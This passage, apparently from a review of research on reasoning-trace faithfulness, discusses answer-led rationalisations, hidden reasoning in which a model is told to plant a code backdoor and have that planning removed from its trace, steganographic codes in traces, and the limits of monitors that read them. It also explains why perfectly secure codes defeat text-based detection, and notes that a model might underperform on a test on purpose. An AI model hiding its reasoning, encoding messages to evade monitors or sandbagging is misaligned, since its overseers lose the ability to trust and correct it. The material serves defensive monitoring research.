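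Peng and colleagues compare the effect of concealment to a finding in psychology that people who try not to think of a white bear think of it more. They hypothesize that a model that has to avoid the answer must keep track of it at every step, and they list ways to test this, such as measuring the model's attention to the answer while it writes. A more ordinary explanation is that avoiding the obvious words makes a trace harder for a reader without the answer to predict, which would also widen the entropy gap.

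The evidence for the rise is not very strong. On Qwen3-8B, the stronger prompt raised trajectory anchoring only from 49.6 to 50.4, and slightly more traces fell in the Reason zone than under the neutral prompt. Two language models also judged 500 traces for signs of dependence on the answer, and Claude Opus 4.6 rated traces from the ordinary concealment prompt as slightly more dependent than neutral ones, while GPT-5.4 rated them as slightly less so. It is safer to conclude that concealment prompts fail to remove the answer's influence than that they increase it.

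In the raw scores, planning with an outline first removed less than a third of the difference between neutral and blind traces. Entropy fell by an average of 0.023 for blind traces, 0.315 for neutral ones, 0.347 for those under the stronger concealment prompt and 0.228 for those with an outline.

### Models trained on these traces

If answer-led traces teach a model to write as though it already knew the answer, training on them should do the most harm on unfamiliar problems. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned several models on 100,000 traces of each kind. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. AIME is the mathematics competition mentioned earlier, GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and the other two benchmarks test open-ended replies and long conversations.

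| Training traces | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70.0 | 58.1 | | |
| Neutral | 33.3 | 49.5 | 50.8 | 38.2 |
| Conceal, stronger version | 33.3 | 51.2 | 52.8 | 33.0 |
| Outline first | 40.0 | 53.2 | 56.3 | 39.4 |
| Outline first, from a model trained to write outlines | 44.2 | 56.6 | 59.5 | 41.2 |

Models trained on traces with lower anchoring performed better, and the one trained on traces from the concealment prompt performed worse on long conversations. But even the best of these models did far worse on AIME than the original model. Peng and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the training questions, which contained little mathematics at that level. Separating the effect of the questions from the effect of seeing the answer would require a model trained on blind traces for the same questions.

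In a comparison on ArenaHard with 16,000 questions, ordinary traces scored 45.2 and neutral answer-led traces scored 44.0, so making the answer visible lowered the score only slightly.

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) provide the missing control for mathematics. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 800 of its own correct responses, written either unaided or with a full solution in view. Its AIME 2025 score was 37.9 before this training, 40.0 after training on the unaided responses, and 12.7 after training on the guided ones. Both sets contained only correct responses, so wrong answers can't explain the difference.

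In a sample of 100 problems, unaided traces averaged 13,054 tokens and 182.5 expressions of uncertainty such as "wait", "maybe" and "hmm", while guided traces averaged 1,873 tokens and 8.8 such expressions. The drop was partly due to length, but the rate also fell from 14 per thousand tokens to about 5. Kim and colleagues suggest that a model needs these expressions to notice mistakes and change its approach. When they penalised the words directly in a separate training run, performance dropped, but by less than it did when they trained the model using their method with a visible solution.

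A short, confident trace is still poor evidence of rationalisation. The solution the model saw included its complete reasoning, so a guided trace partly summarised work already done. When the model saw only the final write-up, its traces were almost as long and hesitant as the unaided ones, averaging 12,036 tokens and 159.8 expressions of uncertainty.

### Using the measures on a trace of unknown origin

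Peng and colleagues knew which traces came from a model that had seen the answer. Checking an unfamiliar trace requires the answer and the model's probabilities, which companies selling model access often don't provide in full. Even with both, the zones would be a weak guide. Every trace in the comparison of prompts came from a model that could see the answer, yet 38% of the neutral ones fell in the Reason zone. A lower boundary would flag more of them, but also more traces written without seeing the answer.

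The blind traces also had an advantage that real faithful traces would not have. Peng and colleagues scored them against a reference answer that another model wrote, which could differ from the blind trace's own conclusion in content, order and wording. In practice, a tester would have only the answer that followed the trace. A faithful trace should help predict that answer because it led to it, and by symmetry the answer should help predict the trace. Both scores would probably rise, narrowing the gap between faithful traces and rationalisations.

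In *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) show that the gap can disappear when answers are short. They had a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model explain 1,000 school maths problems, once with only the question and once with a private answer key. They then applied forced answering after 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each explanation's tokens.

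With the key still in the prompt, the model gave the right answer after the first 10% of the explanation in 99.7% of cases. This is not evidence about the explanation, because the model could also copy the key without one. When Shen and colleagues removed the key and replayed the same text, the figure fell to 12.6%, compared with 11.3% for explanations written without a key. A summary score for how early the answer became available had a median of 0.375 for both kinds of explanation.

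The key had nevertheless affected what the model wrote, although the finished text did not reveal this influence. When Shen and colleagues supplied a wrong key equal to the true answer plus one, accuracy fell from 78.2% to 61.3%, and 272 of the 387 wrong responses gave that wrong number as the answer. A correct derivation of a single number can look much the same whether or not its writer knew the number beforehand, while a long chatbot reply has many details that a trace can give away early. That may be why Peng and colleagues found a difference between blind and answer-led traces and Shen and colleagues did not.

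An earlier version of Peng and colleagues' work used a measure that needs only the trace and a scoring model, not the answer. It averages token entropy within each step of the trace, and is high when these averages vary little overall but jump sharply from one step to the next. At first it seemed to support the concealment result, rising from 55.9 under the neutral prompt to 58.4 under the stronger concealment prompt. After a new comparison with blind traces, the score was level under the neutral and ordinary concealment prompts and only slightly higher under the stronger one. The measure also depended heavily on length (a rank correlation of 0.72), and they dropped it. This makes it less likely that the shape of a trace's entropy curve can be used to recognise a rationalisation.

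Another approach is to ask whether the model needs its trace. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model to write reasoning for questions that already contained the answer. They compared it with a baseline model that learned from the same traces but without the answers in the questions. Their necessity measure uses the surprisal of the model's answer after its trace, s₁, and without any trace, s₀:

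Necessity = (s₀ − s₁) / (s₀ + s₁)

If the answer takes 1 bit to encode with the trace and 3 bits without it, necessity is 2/4, or 0.5. If it takes the same number of bits either way, necessity is zero. On three puzzle tasks that a similar model could rarely solve without a trace, the measure separated the answer-led model from the baseline more and more as training went on.

This was a fairly easy test. The answer was still in the prompt when Liu and colleagues removed the trace, so the model could copy it, much as Shen and colleagues' model did. A harder test would use a model that had settled on an answer without being given one in the prompt. The method also needs the model's probabilities and a healthy baseline, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can confirm a baseline's reasoning is healthy.

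### Predicting the next step of a trace with pieces missing

A trace can also be incomplete because the model did some of the work without writing it down. In 2025, Ivanova, Wong and colleagues tested one way to detect this in *Efficiently Detecting Hidden Reasoning with a Small Predictor Model*, a report from the research programme SPAR. They reasoned that if a trace skips a step, the text that follows should be harder for a smaller model to predict.

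Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the original traces while solving programming problems. In 473 of them it was just solving the problem. In another 473 its instructions also told it to plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes the program give a wrong result for one secret input. Ivanova and colleagues discarded 158 of these because the model had not done so. They then made two kinds of incomplete trace:

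- Randomly cut traces, in which each line had a 20%, 40% or 60% chance of being deleted.
- Stripped traces, from which Claude removed the passages about the backdoor. This took out 26% of the text on average.

The predictor was QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. In the first test, it computed the perplexity of each trace. Average perplexity rose steadily with the share of lines cut, but the distributions overlapped so much that using perplexity to tell a stripped trace from an honest one was close to guessing.

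A small calculation suggests why removing steps changes perplexity so little. Take a trace of 1,000 tokens that averages 1 bit per token, for a perplexity of 2. Suppose ten cuts each add 5 bits of surprisal to the words just after them. The total rises from 1,000 bits to 1,050, and the perplexity from 2 to 2.07. Perplexity could easily vary more than that from one programming problem to another.

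A capable predictor may also be able to fill in a missing step. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) found that removing steps from reasoning given to a model lowered its accuracy by about 2% on average. The small Ministral 3B lost 15%, but most large models lost little or nothing, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote out the missing steps itself. Accuracy doesn't directly measure how well a model predicts the next line, but the text after a gap should be less surprising to a model that can reconstruct the missing step.

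Showing QwQ-32B the programming problem made no meaningful difference to its perplexity on the trace. This puzzled Ivanova and colleagues, who had expected the model to predict the trace much less well without the problem. The result weakens the idea that perplexity reflected how well each step followed from the problem.

The second test worked on whole sentences. QwQ-32B read the problem and part of the trace, then wrote the next step. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged whether this step captured the main idea of the real one, so that QwQ-32B wasn't penalised for using different words. A trace's score was the share of steps that QwQ-32B got right. The method separated randomly cut traces from intact ones almost perfectly, and distinguished stripped traces from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.925.

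The 0.925 is weaker evidence than it looks that the method detects gaps, because it may have been detecting something else. Intact backdoor traces were the hardest to predict, and stripping them made them easier. If missing steps were the main difficulty, stripping should have made them harder. More likely, talk of a backdoor is hard to predict from an innocent programming problem alone, and some of it survived the stripping. Ivanova and colleagues say Claude may not have removed every sign of the plan. The random cuts are better evidence that the method can detect gaps, because the cut and intact traces came from the same originals.

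### What a yes/no monitor would catch

For comparison, Ivanova and colleagues also used a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to check each trace for skipped reasoning. It flagged 31% of honest traces with a fifth of their lines cut, and 13% of intact ones.

As with the detector of rare unfaithful traces described earlier, most alarms would be false if gaps were rare. Suppose 1 trace in 100 has gaps like these, and the monitor reads 10,000 traces:

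| | Traces | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| With gaps | 100 | 31 | 69 |
| Intact | 9,900 | 1,287 | 8,613 |

Of the 1,318 alarms, 31 are correct, or about 1 in 43. For even half of the alarms to be correct, the monitor would have to flag only about 0.3% of intact traces while still catching 31% of the others.

The monitor also flagged 52% of intact backdoor traces, and removing steps from them changed the rate by only 2 percentage points. Like the step predictor, the monitor seems to have reacted to strange content as well as to missing steps.

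### Cut traces and reasoning that was never written

A reader of the report objected that deleting text is a poor substitute for reasoning that a model does not write down. A model that does a step internally writes the rest of the trace without that step, and can make the text flow. When an experimenter deletes a line, the following lines still depend on it. They may use a variable that the trace no longer defines, or begin with "this means" when the thing "this" refers to is gone. A predictor can assign low probability to such lines even if it cannot detect a step that the model never wrote.

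The reader suggested a more realistic test, using questions that need some reasoning but that a model can answer without writing any. The model should also have a reason to hide its reasoning, such as a bias in the reasoning or an instruction to hide it. The reader expected such cases to be harder to detect. Ivanova and colleagues likewise say that random cuts may be a crude approximation, and that nobody should adopt their methods in their current state.

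In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues have a model answer under a neutral prompt, with explicit reasoning, and with an instruction not to reason. They then measure whether its behaviour under the neutral prompt is closer to its behaviour when it reasons explicitly or when it is told not to reason. This method compares several runs of the model instead of removing steps or looking for a gap in one text.

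More natural tests of whether a model copied its answer are also becoming available. One task in *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, by Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, is to decide whether a model worked out an answer or took it from a hint. The paper compares classifiers that use the model's activations, classifiers that use word frequencies, and language models that read the trace. None of these methods uses perplexity or token entropy, so nobody yet knows how well the measures in these experiments would do on that task.

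## Theory and experiments on hidden codes in traces

A trace may also carry a hidden code, such as a message encoded in its choices between "so" and "thus". The obvious way to look for a code is to check whether the text differs statistically from text without one. The cryptographer Christian Cachin based his definition of a secure code on this kind of check.

### Cachin's definition

Let P₀ be the probability distribution of innocent texts and P₁ the distribution of texts that carry a code. In the version that Anwar and colleagues use, a scheme is ε-secure if the divergence (relative entropy) between the two is at most ε:

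D(P₁‖P₀) = Σ P₁(x) log₂ [P₁(x) / P₀(x)] ≤ ε

The sum runs over all possible texts x. The divergence is also the average number of extra bits needed to compress code-carrying texts with a compressor designed for innocent ones. If the divergence is zero, the two distributions are identical and the scheme is perfectly secure.

Suppose a model normally writes "so" three-quarters of the time and "thus" one-quarter. If it uses the two words to send a random string of zeros and ones, each word will appear half the time. The divergence is ½ log₂(2/3) + ½ log₂ 2, or about 0.21 bits per choice. If the model normally used the words equally often, the divergence would be zero, but each choice would still convey one bit of the message.

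A perfectly secure scheme produces text with the same distribution as innocent text, so no test on the text alone can detect it. Perplexity, average entropy and compression ratio are all computed from the text, so their distributions are also the same for both kinds of text. Every such test has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. More computing power doesn't help, and neither does knowing the exact distribution of innocent text.

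If half of the texts carry a code, the best possible test for an imperfect scheme is right with probability (1 + TV)/2. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ assign to any set of texts. For a single "so" or "thus" in the example above, TV is 0.25. The best test classifies "thus" as code and "so" as innocent, and is right 62.5% of the time.

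TV is at most √(ε ln 2 / 2), where ε is the divergence in bits, so a divergence of 0.03 bits limits any test on a single text to about 55% accuracy. Divergence adds up across independent texts, so 100 such traces have a total divergence of 3 bits, and the formula no longer rules out reliable detection. For a perfect scheme, the total stays at zero however many traces one collects.

A perfectly secure scheme can't hide more bits than the entropy of the innocent text, because it can hide information only in choices the model would normally make at random. A trace of 1,000 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5 bits per token can hide at most 500 bits, though a single bit is enough to convey a yes or a no.

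Anwar and colleagues note that modern generative models make perfectly secure schemes increasingly practical, because ordinary language leaves so many choices open. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026) adds that security depends on the observer's abilities as well as on what innocent text looks like. A scheme with a divergence above zero can still be safe from an observer who lacks the computing power to exploit the difference.

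### The missing reference for innocent traces

Detecting an imperfect scheme requires knowing what text without a hidden code looks like. Suppose a trace contains 100 choices between "so" and "thus", and "thus" appears 50 times. If the model normally writes "thus" a quarter of the time, the expected count is about 25, with a standard deviation of 4.3, so 50 would be very suspicious. But 50 is the expected count if the model normally uses the two words equally often.

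In some settings, the physical properties of the communication channel determine what signals without a hidden code look like. Reasoning traces have no such external standard, because the model itself determines what they look like. Anwar and colleagues point out that collecting a reference set of traces without a code is circular, because picking them out already requires a way to detect codes.

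Traces from another model are a poor substitute because normal reasoning varies considerably with the model and its training. The detectors trained on rewritten scientific abstracts failed on some newer model versions, even though none of those models was hiding anything.

Without a reference, some researchers ask a language model whether a trace looks suspicious or illegible. This can miss a good code, which looks normal, and can flag strange text that may be a harmless by-product of training. OpenAI's o3, for example, has written traces with very unusual word choices, and Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether these are harmless or an attempt at encoded reasoning. A perplexity test would have the same problem, because it might flag o3's odd wording but wouldn't show whether that wording encoded any reasoning.

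### Comparing two readers

Anwar and colleagues propose looking instead at what readers can do with a trace. They compare a reader who may know the code, usually the model that wrote the trace, with a trusted reader of similar ability who doesn't know it. If the trace helps the first reader more, it probably contains something the second can't use.

Both readers get a task X with a correct answer Y, first without the trace Z and then with it. U(Y|X) is the best average score a reader can achieve without the trace, and U(Y|X,Z) is the best it can achieve with it. The reader's gain is

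I = U(Y|X,Z) − U(Y|X)

and the steganographic gap is the difference between the gains of the knowing reader and the comparison reader:

Δ = I_know − I_comp

The gap is in the same units as the score, so they also define a normalised version:

Δ/I_know = 1 − I_comp/I_know

If a trace raises the knowing reader's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the comparison reader's from 50% to 60%, the gains are 0.4 and 0.1. The gap is 0.3 and the normalised gap is 0.75, so the comparison reader misses three-quarters of the knowing reader's gain. The normalised gap has no meaning if the trace doesn't help the knowing reader.

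This measure generalises Xu and colleagues' usable information, which is the special case where readers are scored by the log-probability they give to the correct answer. Anwar and colleagues mostly use accuracy instead, because comparing log-probabilities between different models is unreliable and sensitive to style.

Cachin's measure is closely related to a special case of the normalised gap. Suppose the task is to say whether a text carries a code, half of the texts do, and the knowing reader can always tell. The knowing reader's gain over guessing is ½. The best comparison reader gains TV/2, where TV is the total variation distance between texts with and without the code, so the normalised gap is 1 − TV. The gap is therefore largest for the schemes that are hardest to detect from the text, and it reaches its maximum of 1 when a scheme is perfectly secure. This calculation assumes a reader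 who always recognises the code, and someone checking a released model may not have one.

The two approaches can disagree on other tasks. A statistical test is generally more likely to detect a code that carries more bits, whereas the gap depends on how useful those bits are for the chosen task. A single hidden bit can produce a large gap if it determines the answer, but a long hidden serial number produces no gap.

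### The coin-flip experiment

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on a coin problem similar to the earlier compression example, but with at most eight flips. They used three versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. One tracked the coin in plain words, another used one codeword for heads and one for tails, and the third used two interchangeable codewords for each. Every version served as both knowing reader and comparison reader. The readers had to name the coin's final state without any reasoning of their own.

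| Version that wrote the trace (knowing reader) | Comparison reader | Knowing reader's gain | Comparison reader's gain | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four codewords | Plain words | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Four codewords | Two codewords | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Two codewords | Plain words | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Plain words | Plain words | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.01 |

In the first row, the trace raised the knowing reader's accuracy by 52 percentage points. Guessing a coin flip is right about half the time, so this is nearly all the improvement possible. The normalised gap of 0.92 means that the comparison reader, who didn't know the codewords, got only 8% of that benefit, or about 4 percentage points.

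The comparison reader lacks two codewords in both of the middle rows, but it knows the other two codewords in one row and none in the second. The large difference between these rows is therefore not very surprising, though Anwar and colleagues find it interesting because the number of missing codewords is the same.

The gap was close to zero when the same version played both parts, which matters because the measure would be useless if it indicated hidden codes in plain reasoning.

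### How the gap responds to the amount of code

Another experiment varied how much of a trace the comparison reader could read. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote ordinary traces and later read them unaltered, while the comparison reader saw them with some words scrambled by a simple letter substitution. The table gives normalised gaps calculated from the published accuracy figures. The comparison reader is a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model in the last column and the 14-billion-parameter model itself in the others. MMLU-Pro is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

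| Words scrambled | Coin flips | School maths | MMLU-Pro | School maths, smaller comparison reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.01 | −0.32 |
| 20% | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.16 | −0.09 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| 80% | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The gap rises smoothly with the share of scrambled words, but not in proportion to it. With half the words scrambled, the comparison reader still got 80% of the benefit on the coin problem, probably because a short trace about a coin is very repetitive.

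The values are negative because the smaller model gained more from a readable trace. Without a trace, it solved only 15% of the maths problems, compared with 32% for the larger model. With a readable trace, both solved more than 90%. When 20% of the words were scrambled, this extra gain still outweighed the damage, so the gap stayed negative. Using a weak comparison reader can therefore hide a code that a matched reader would have revealed.

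These texts are much easier to detect than a well-made code. A page of scrambled words has very high perplexity, and a coin trace that never mentions heads or tails looks odd to any reader. An ordinary statistical test would probably have flagged most of these texts. The experiments show that the gap changes in the expected direction as a reader loses access to information, but they don't test it on perfectly secure schemes, where it would be most useful.

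In further experiments with more ordinary-looking text, Anwar and colleagues planted six codes in summaries of loan applications: two in formatting, two in wording and two in content. A reader who knew the code could predict the loan decision every time. A reader without it had to rely on the applicant's finances, which determined the decision in only about 70% of cases, so the gap between the two readers should have been about 0.3.

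The gap was between 0.27 and 0.34 for four of the codes. For a fifth it was 0.52, because the comparison reader had learned from shorter, plainer summaries and did poorly on this style. When it rewrote each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, reducing the gap to about 0.35. Rewriting didn't reduce the sixth gap, which was 0.48. Those summaries contained invented details that misled the comparison reader, while the knowing reader had learned to ignore them.

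### Cues that anyone can read

A model can convey information indirectly without using a hidden code. In another loan experiment, the tone of the model's summaries conveyed the likely decision. The measure correctly did not count this as a code, since any capable reader can recognise a negative tone. With the summary, both the model and an untrained version of it predicted about 88% of the decisions correctly. The normalised gap was −1.00 because the untrained version did worse without the summary and so gained twice as much from it.

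The tone depended on the applicant's nationality, which had determined the decisions in the training data. Anwar and colleagues therefore also asked both readers to name the nationality. Neither did better with the summary, so the gap was zero. This zero is much less informative than the zeros for matched readers, because the model had learned to write differently about the two groups but couldn't use the difference when asked directly. A model may therefore put information into a text that it can't extract on request, and the gap won't measure that information.

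A gap of zero also doesn't show that a trace is faithful, because a rationalisation in plain English is equally readable to everyone. Of the four kinds of trace described at the start, the measure tests only for the hidden code.

### The choice of task

The gap also depends on the readers' task. The letter substitution leaves digits unchanged, so Anwar and colleagues wrote numbers out as words before scrambling the maths traces. In a separate test, they kept the digits and gave the readers two tasks: answering the maths question, and deciding whether the trace contained a remark about being tested. They had inserted such a remark into some of the traces.

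When every word in the trace was scrambled, the knowing reader gained 0.584 from it on the maths task and the comparison reader gained 0.577. The gap was very small because the comparison reader could follow the numbers. On the other task, the gains were 0.452 and 0.004. The normalised gap was therefore about 0.01 on the maths task and 0.99 on the other, although the traces were scrambled in the same way.

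A low gap on the task the model was solving is weak evidence that the trace contains no other hidden content. Testing for a particular kind of hidden content requires a task that depends on it. Anwar and colleagues suggest using a set of tasks, each based on a specific threat.

### What counts as a comparable reader

A comparison reader should differ from the knowing reader only in not knowing the code. This is hard to arrange, and Anwar and colleagues show with a simple example that other differences can create a gap even when there is no code. Suppose a signal is a noisy measurement of a yes-or-no fact. A competent reader can use it to be right 69% of the time, while a reader that always gives the same answer is right 50% of the time, which is a gap of 0.19.

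General ability does not reliably predict which readers are well matched. In one experiment, a version of GPT-4.1 reasoned in a cipher about a program with a backdoor, and readers had to find the secret input that triggered it. On one set of traces, the knowing reader found the secret 87% of the time, ordinary GPT-4.1 80% and the newer GPT-5 only 30%. The gap was 0.09 with GPT-4.1 as the comparison reader and 0.56 with GPT-5. Anwar and colleagues suggest that models from the same family may share habits that help them read each other's ciphers, or that GPT-5's safeguards may have been stricter.

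At the last stage of training in the cipher, the knowing reader's success rate fell to 24%, and GPT-5 never found the secret. The normalised gap with GPT-5 therefore rose to its maximum of 1, while the ordinary gap fell to 0.24. The model had mostly lost the ability to use the cipher, but anyone looking only at the normalised gap would think the cipher had become more effective, so it is safer to report both gaps.

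*Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example of mismatched ability. Three models received the same 158 texts with hidden messages, and the encoding rule. Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only one. Using Gemini as the knowing reader and Claude as the comparison reader would give a normalised gap of 0.99, even though both had the rule. Gemini had an advantage because it had written 153 of the texts.

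Further tests suggest that much of the difficulty was in finding the symbols. On a set of 72 texts, Claude's successes rose from 5 to 57 when it was given instructions for extracting the symbols, while GPT-5.4-mini's rose only from 16 to 30. A reader's failure therefore doesn't prove that a text has no code. Across 7,200 texts, Tailor and colleagues found 168 cases in which a program could reconstruct a message that the model reading the text had missed.

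Even when a model recovers a hidden message, it may not have read every symbol. When a single character of the hidden message was changed in 58 texts, Gemini returned the old message 44 times and the new one only four times. It may have been guessing a likely word from partial evidence. This matters less for the steganographic gap than for a test of exact decoding, since a reader who guesses well from the trace still benefits from it. But guessing makes it harder to tell how much of the message the reader extracted.

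When Anwar and colleagues made the comparison readers think for longer about the coin traces, the gap shrank, and the readers more often worked out which codeword stood for heads. A large gap with a reader that thinks only briefly might therefore mean only that it stopped too early. Comparing several readers of different abilities helps, because a gap that persists with the most capable ones is better evidence of a code.

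The measure can also help make traces more readable. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite the coin traces to shrink the gap without changing the knowing reader's answers. The normalised gap fell from 0.93 to 0.06. The knowing reader's gain stayed at 0.51 and the comparison reader's rose from 0.04 to 0.48, so the rewriting made the content readable instead of destroying it.

### Conditions for using the measure

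Anwar and colleagues list three conditions for the test. The tester must be able to capture the trace and show it to each reader separately. The tester must also be able to score their responses without letting them do anything harmful or irreversible. And the hidden content must affect the responses during the test, not later.

Reasoning traces usually meet the first two conditions, since one can replay them to any model and run the output in a closed environment. Anwar and colleagues think traces also meet the third, because a model uses its reasoning straight away. This is true of reasoning that leads to the next answer, but less certain for an agent that works for days and might store something in its notes for later.

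The tester also needs tasks with known answers, which excludes many of the open-ended questions people ask models. The formula uses the best score each reader can achieve, but an experiment measures only the score a reader gets with a particular prompt. Underestimating the comparison reader's best score makes the gap too large, and underestimating the knowing reader's makes it too small. A model that recognised the test could deliberately do badly, although Anwar and colleagues argue that this would be hard to do convincingly without knowing how good the comparison reader is.

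The test also has theoretical limits. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite set of tasks, some code would produce no gap on any of them but would produce one on another task. Adding tasks never reduces coverage but can't make it complete. Information can also be useless in the test and become useful later, when the model learns another fact that the tester left out. Harmless hidden content, such as a watermark identifying which company's model wrote a text, normally produces no gap, which is an advantage if the aim is to find dangerous codes.

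A model that develops a private shorthand for efficiency would also produce a positive gap, so the gap doesn't show that the model meant to hide anything. The shorthand is still a problem for anyone monitoring the model, but it calls for a different response than deliberate concealment does.

The most important limit of these experiments is that the researchers planted every private code, so they knew that it existed, which reader understood it and which task would reveal it. Someone checking a released model knows none of this. Codes that arise on their own in training might also be noisier than planted ones, or combine several methods. An earlier version of the same model could serve as the comparison reader, but further training usually changes a model's abilities as well as its style, so a gap between the two versions would be hard to interpret. Anthropic's check for encoded reasoning,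 which retrains a model on paraphrased traces, doesn't need a comparison reader, but it works only if the paraphrases remove the code and keep the reasoning.

For now, the two approaches are probably most useful together. Anwar and colleagues suggest screening large numbers of texts with statistical tests that take little compute, and measuring the gap in cases that deserve a closer look. Perplexity could do some of that screening for crude codes, as long as nobody treats a normal score as evidence that a trace has no hidden code.

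## Tests of token entropy in ordinary reasoning traces

Researchers have no record of which parts of an ordinary trace are genuine, because nobody has planted an answer or deleted a step. Many have instead used token entropy to look for the steps that the answer depends on. If entropy identified those steps, it could help show whether a trace is faithful.

### Decision points or noise

At most positions in a trace, a model is nearly certain which token comes next. It is less certain at a few positions, for example where it could either continue a calculation or write "wait" and check the last line. Some researchers regard these high-entropy tokens as the decisions in a trace, and the rest as filler that carries out those decisions. Their best-known evidence is a training experiment by Shenzhi Wang and colleagues, which Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) summarise in *ERR+*. Reinforcement learning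 on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy ("forking tokens") worked at least as well as training on all of them.

High token entropy shows where a model has the most to learn, but the tokens that help it reach its answer may be elsewhere. A model that is almost certain to write "169" after "25 + 144 =" has little to learn at that position, but a step two lines later may still depend on the number.

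Other researchers treat high-entropy tokens as noise. Chen Huang and colleagues found that deleting them could raise accuracy, and later rewarded models for avoiding them. Both views have experimental support, but *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that hardly any of these experiments checked whether deleting text at random would have worked just as well.

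### Removing the most predictable steps

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, did make this comparison. They treat each block of text between blank lines as a step, and define its step entropy as the sum of its token entropies:

H(S_i | S_<i) = Σ_j H(t_i,j | c_i,j)

Here t_i,j is the j-th token of step i, and c_i,j is the question and everything the model wrote before that token. A step of four tokens with entropies of 0, 0.5, 0 and 1.5 bits has a step entropy of 2 bits. Because long steps tend to have higher totals, the paper also divides the step entropy by the number of tokens, which gives 0.5 bits in this example.

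They justify removing low-entropy steps with an inequality. If A is the answer, then

I(S_j; A | all other steps) ≤ H(S_j | S_<j)

Once the reader has the other steps, a step can't add more information about the answer than its own entropy. This bound holds for an ideal reader. In the coin example, a model that has learned the rule writes every state with almost no entropy. The bound then implies that each state adds almost no information, although the model may be unable to reach the last state without writing the others.

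Li and colleagues had a model write a full trace, then replaced the lowest-entropy 80% of its steps with a placeholder. They gave the shortened trace back to the model and made it answer immediately. The table shows accuracy in percent with the full and shortened traces.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 88.2 → 88.2 | 63.3 → 56.7 | 35.7 → 35.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 84.4 → 82.2 | 65.5 → 58.6 | 58.6 → 51.7 |
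| Qwen3-8B | 91.4 → 91.1 | 79.3 → 81.5 | 76.9 → 76.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 92.4 → 91.8 | 79.1 → 74.1 | 66.7 → 65.5 |

Li and colleagues describe the loss as minor, which is true on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Several AIME scores fell by 5 to 7 points, but AIME has only 30 problems a year, so this is a difference of about two problems.

A small loss of accuracy after shortening a trace is also weak evidence if the model hardly needs the trace. On grade-school maths problems, QwQ-32B scored 94.1% with its full trace, 93.6% with the shortened one and 93.9% with none. On AIME 2024, it scored 62.1% with no trace, so the text left after shortening was clearly useful there.

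The comparison with random removal used 50 problems and one model, DeepSeek-R1-7B. Accuracy held steady until more than 80% of the low-entropy steps were removed, but it began to fall when 40% of steps were removed at random. Removing high-entropy steps lowered accuracy immediately, and beyond 40% the model did worse than with no trace.

This comparison counts steps rather than the amount of text, so its support for entropy is weaker than it looks. Low-entropy steps are mostly short, and the lowest-entropy 80% of steps contained only about 40% of the tokens. A random 40% of steps also contains about 40% of the tokens, so the two methods began to fail after removing roughly the same amount of text. The highest-entropy 20% of steps held the other 60% or so of the tokens. Removing them first quickly deletes most of the trace, which could explain the sudden drop without any special role for entropy.

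### The comparison with random sentences

The re-test in *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* avoids this problem by having every method keep the same number of tokens. The researchers tested six models from three families on mathematics, graduate-level science questions and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. They ranked the sentences of each trace by average token entropy, kept between 1% and 90% of the text, and had the model answer from what was left.

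They divided the accuracy after each cut by the accuracy with the full trace, then averaged these ratios across all the amounts of text kept. A score of 1 means the cuts did not reduce accuracy. Keeping the high-entropy sentences corresponds to the method of Li and colleagues.

| Model | Benchmark | Random sentences kept | Low-entropy kept | High-entropy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2025 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
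| Qwen3-14B | ZebraLogic | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| gpt-oss-20b | AIME 2025 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| gpt-oss-20b | ZebraLogic | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| gpt-oss-120b | AIME 2025 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| gpt-oss-120b | ZebraLogic | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

On AIME 2025, keeping high-entropy sentences did worse than random selection for all six models. Across all 36 combinations of model and benchmark, neither entropy method beat random selection by more than 0.03, and keeping low-entropy sentences did worse than random by as much as 0.14. So traces contain a lot of text that a model doesn't need to answer, but sentence entropy doesn't identify that text.

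The re-test differed from the original study. It omitted the DeepSeek models that Li and colleagues used, worked with sentences instead of longer steps, and left no placeholder where text was missing. The placeholder probably matters little, since Li and colleagues found that when they removed 80% of steps, deleting them outright made no difference to accuracy. The re-test also excluded any trace longer than 16,384 tokens, which would have removed some of the hardest problems.

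### The advantage of digits

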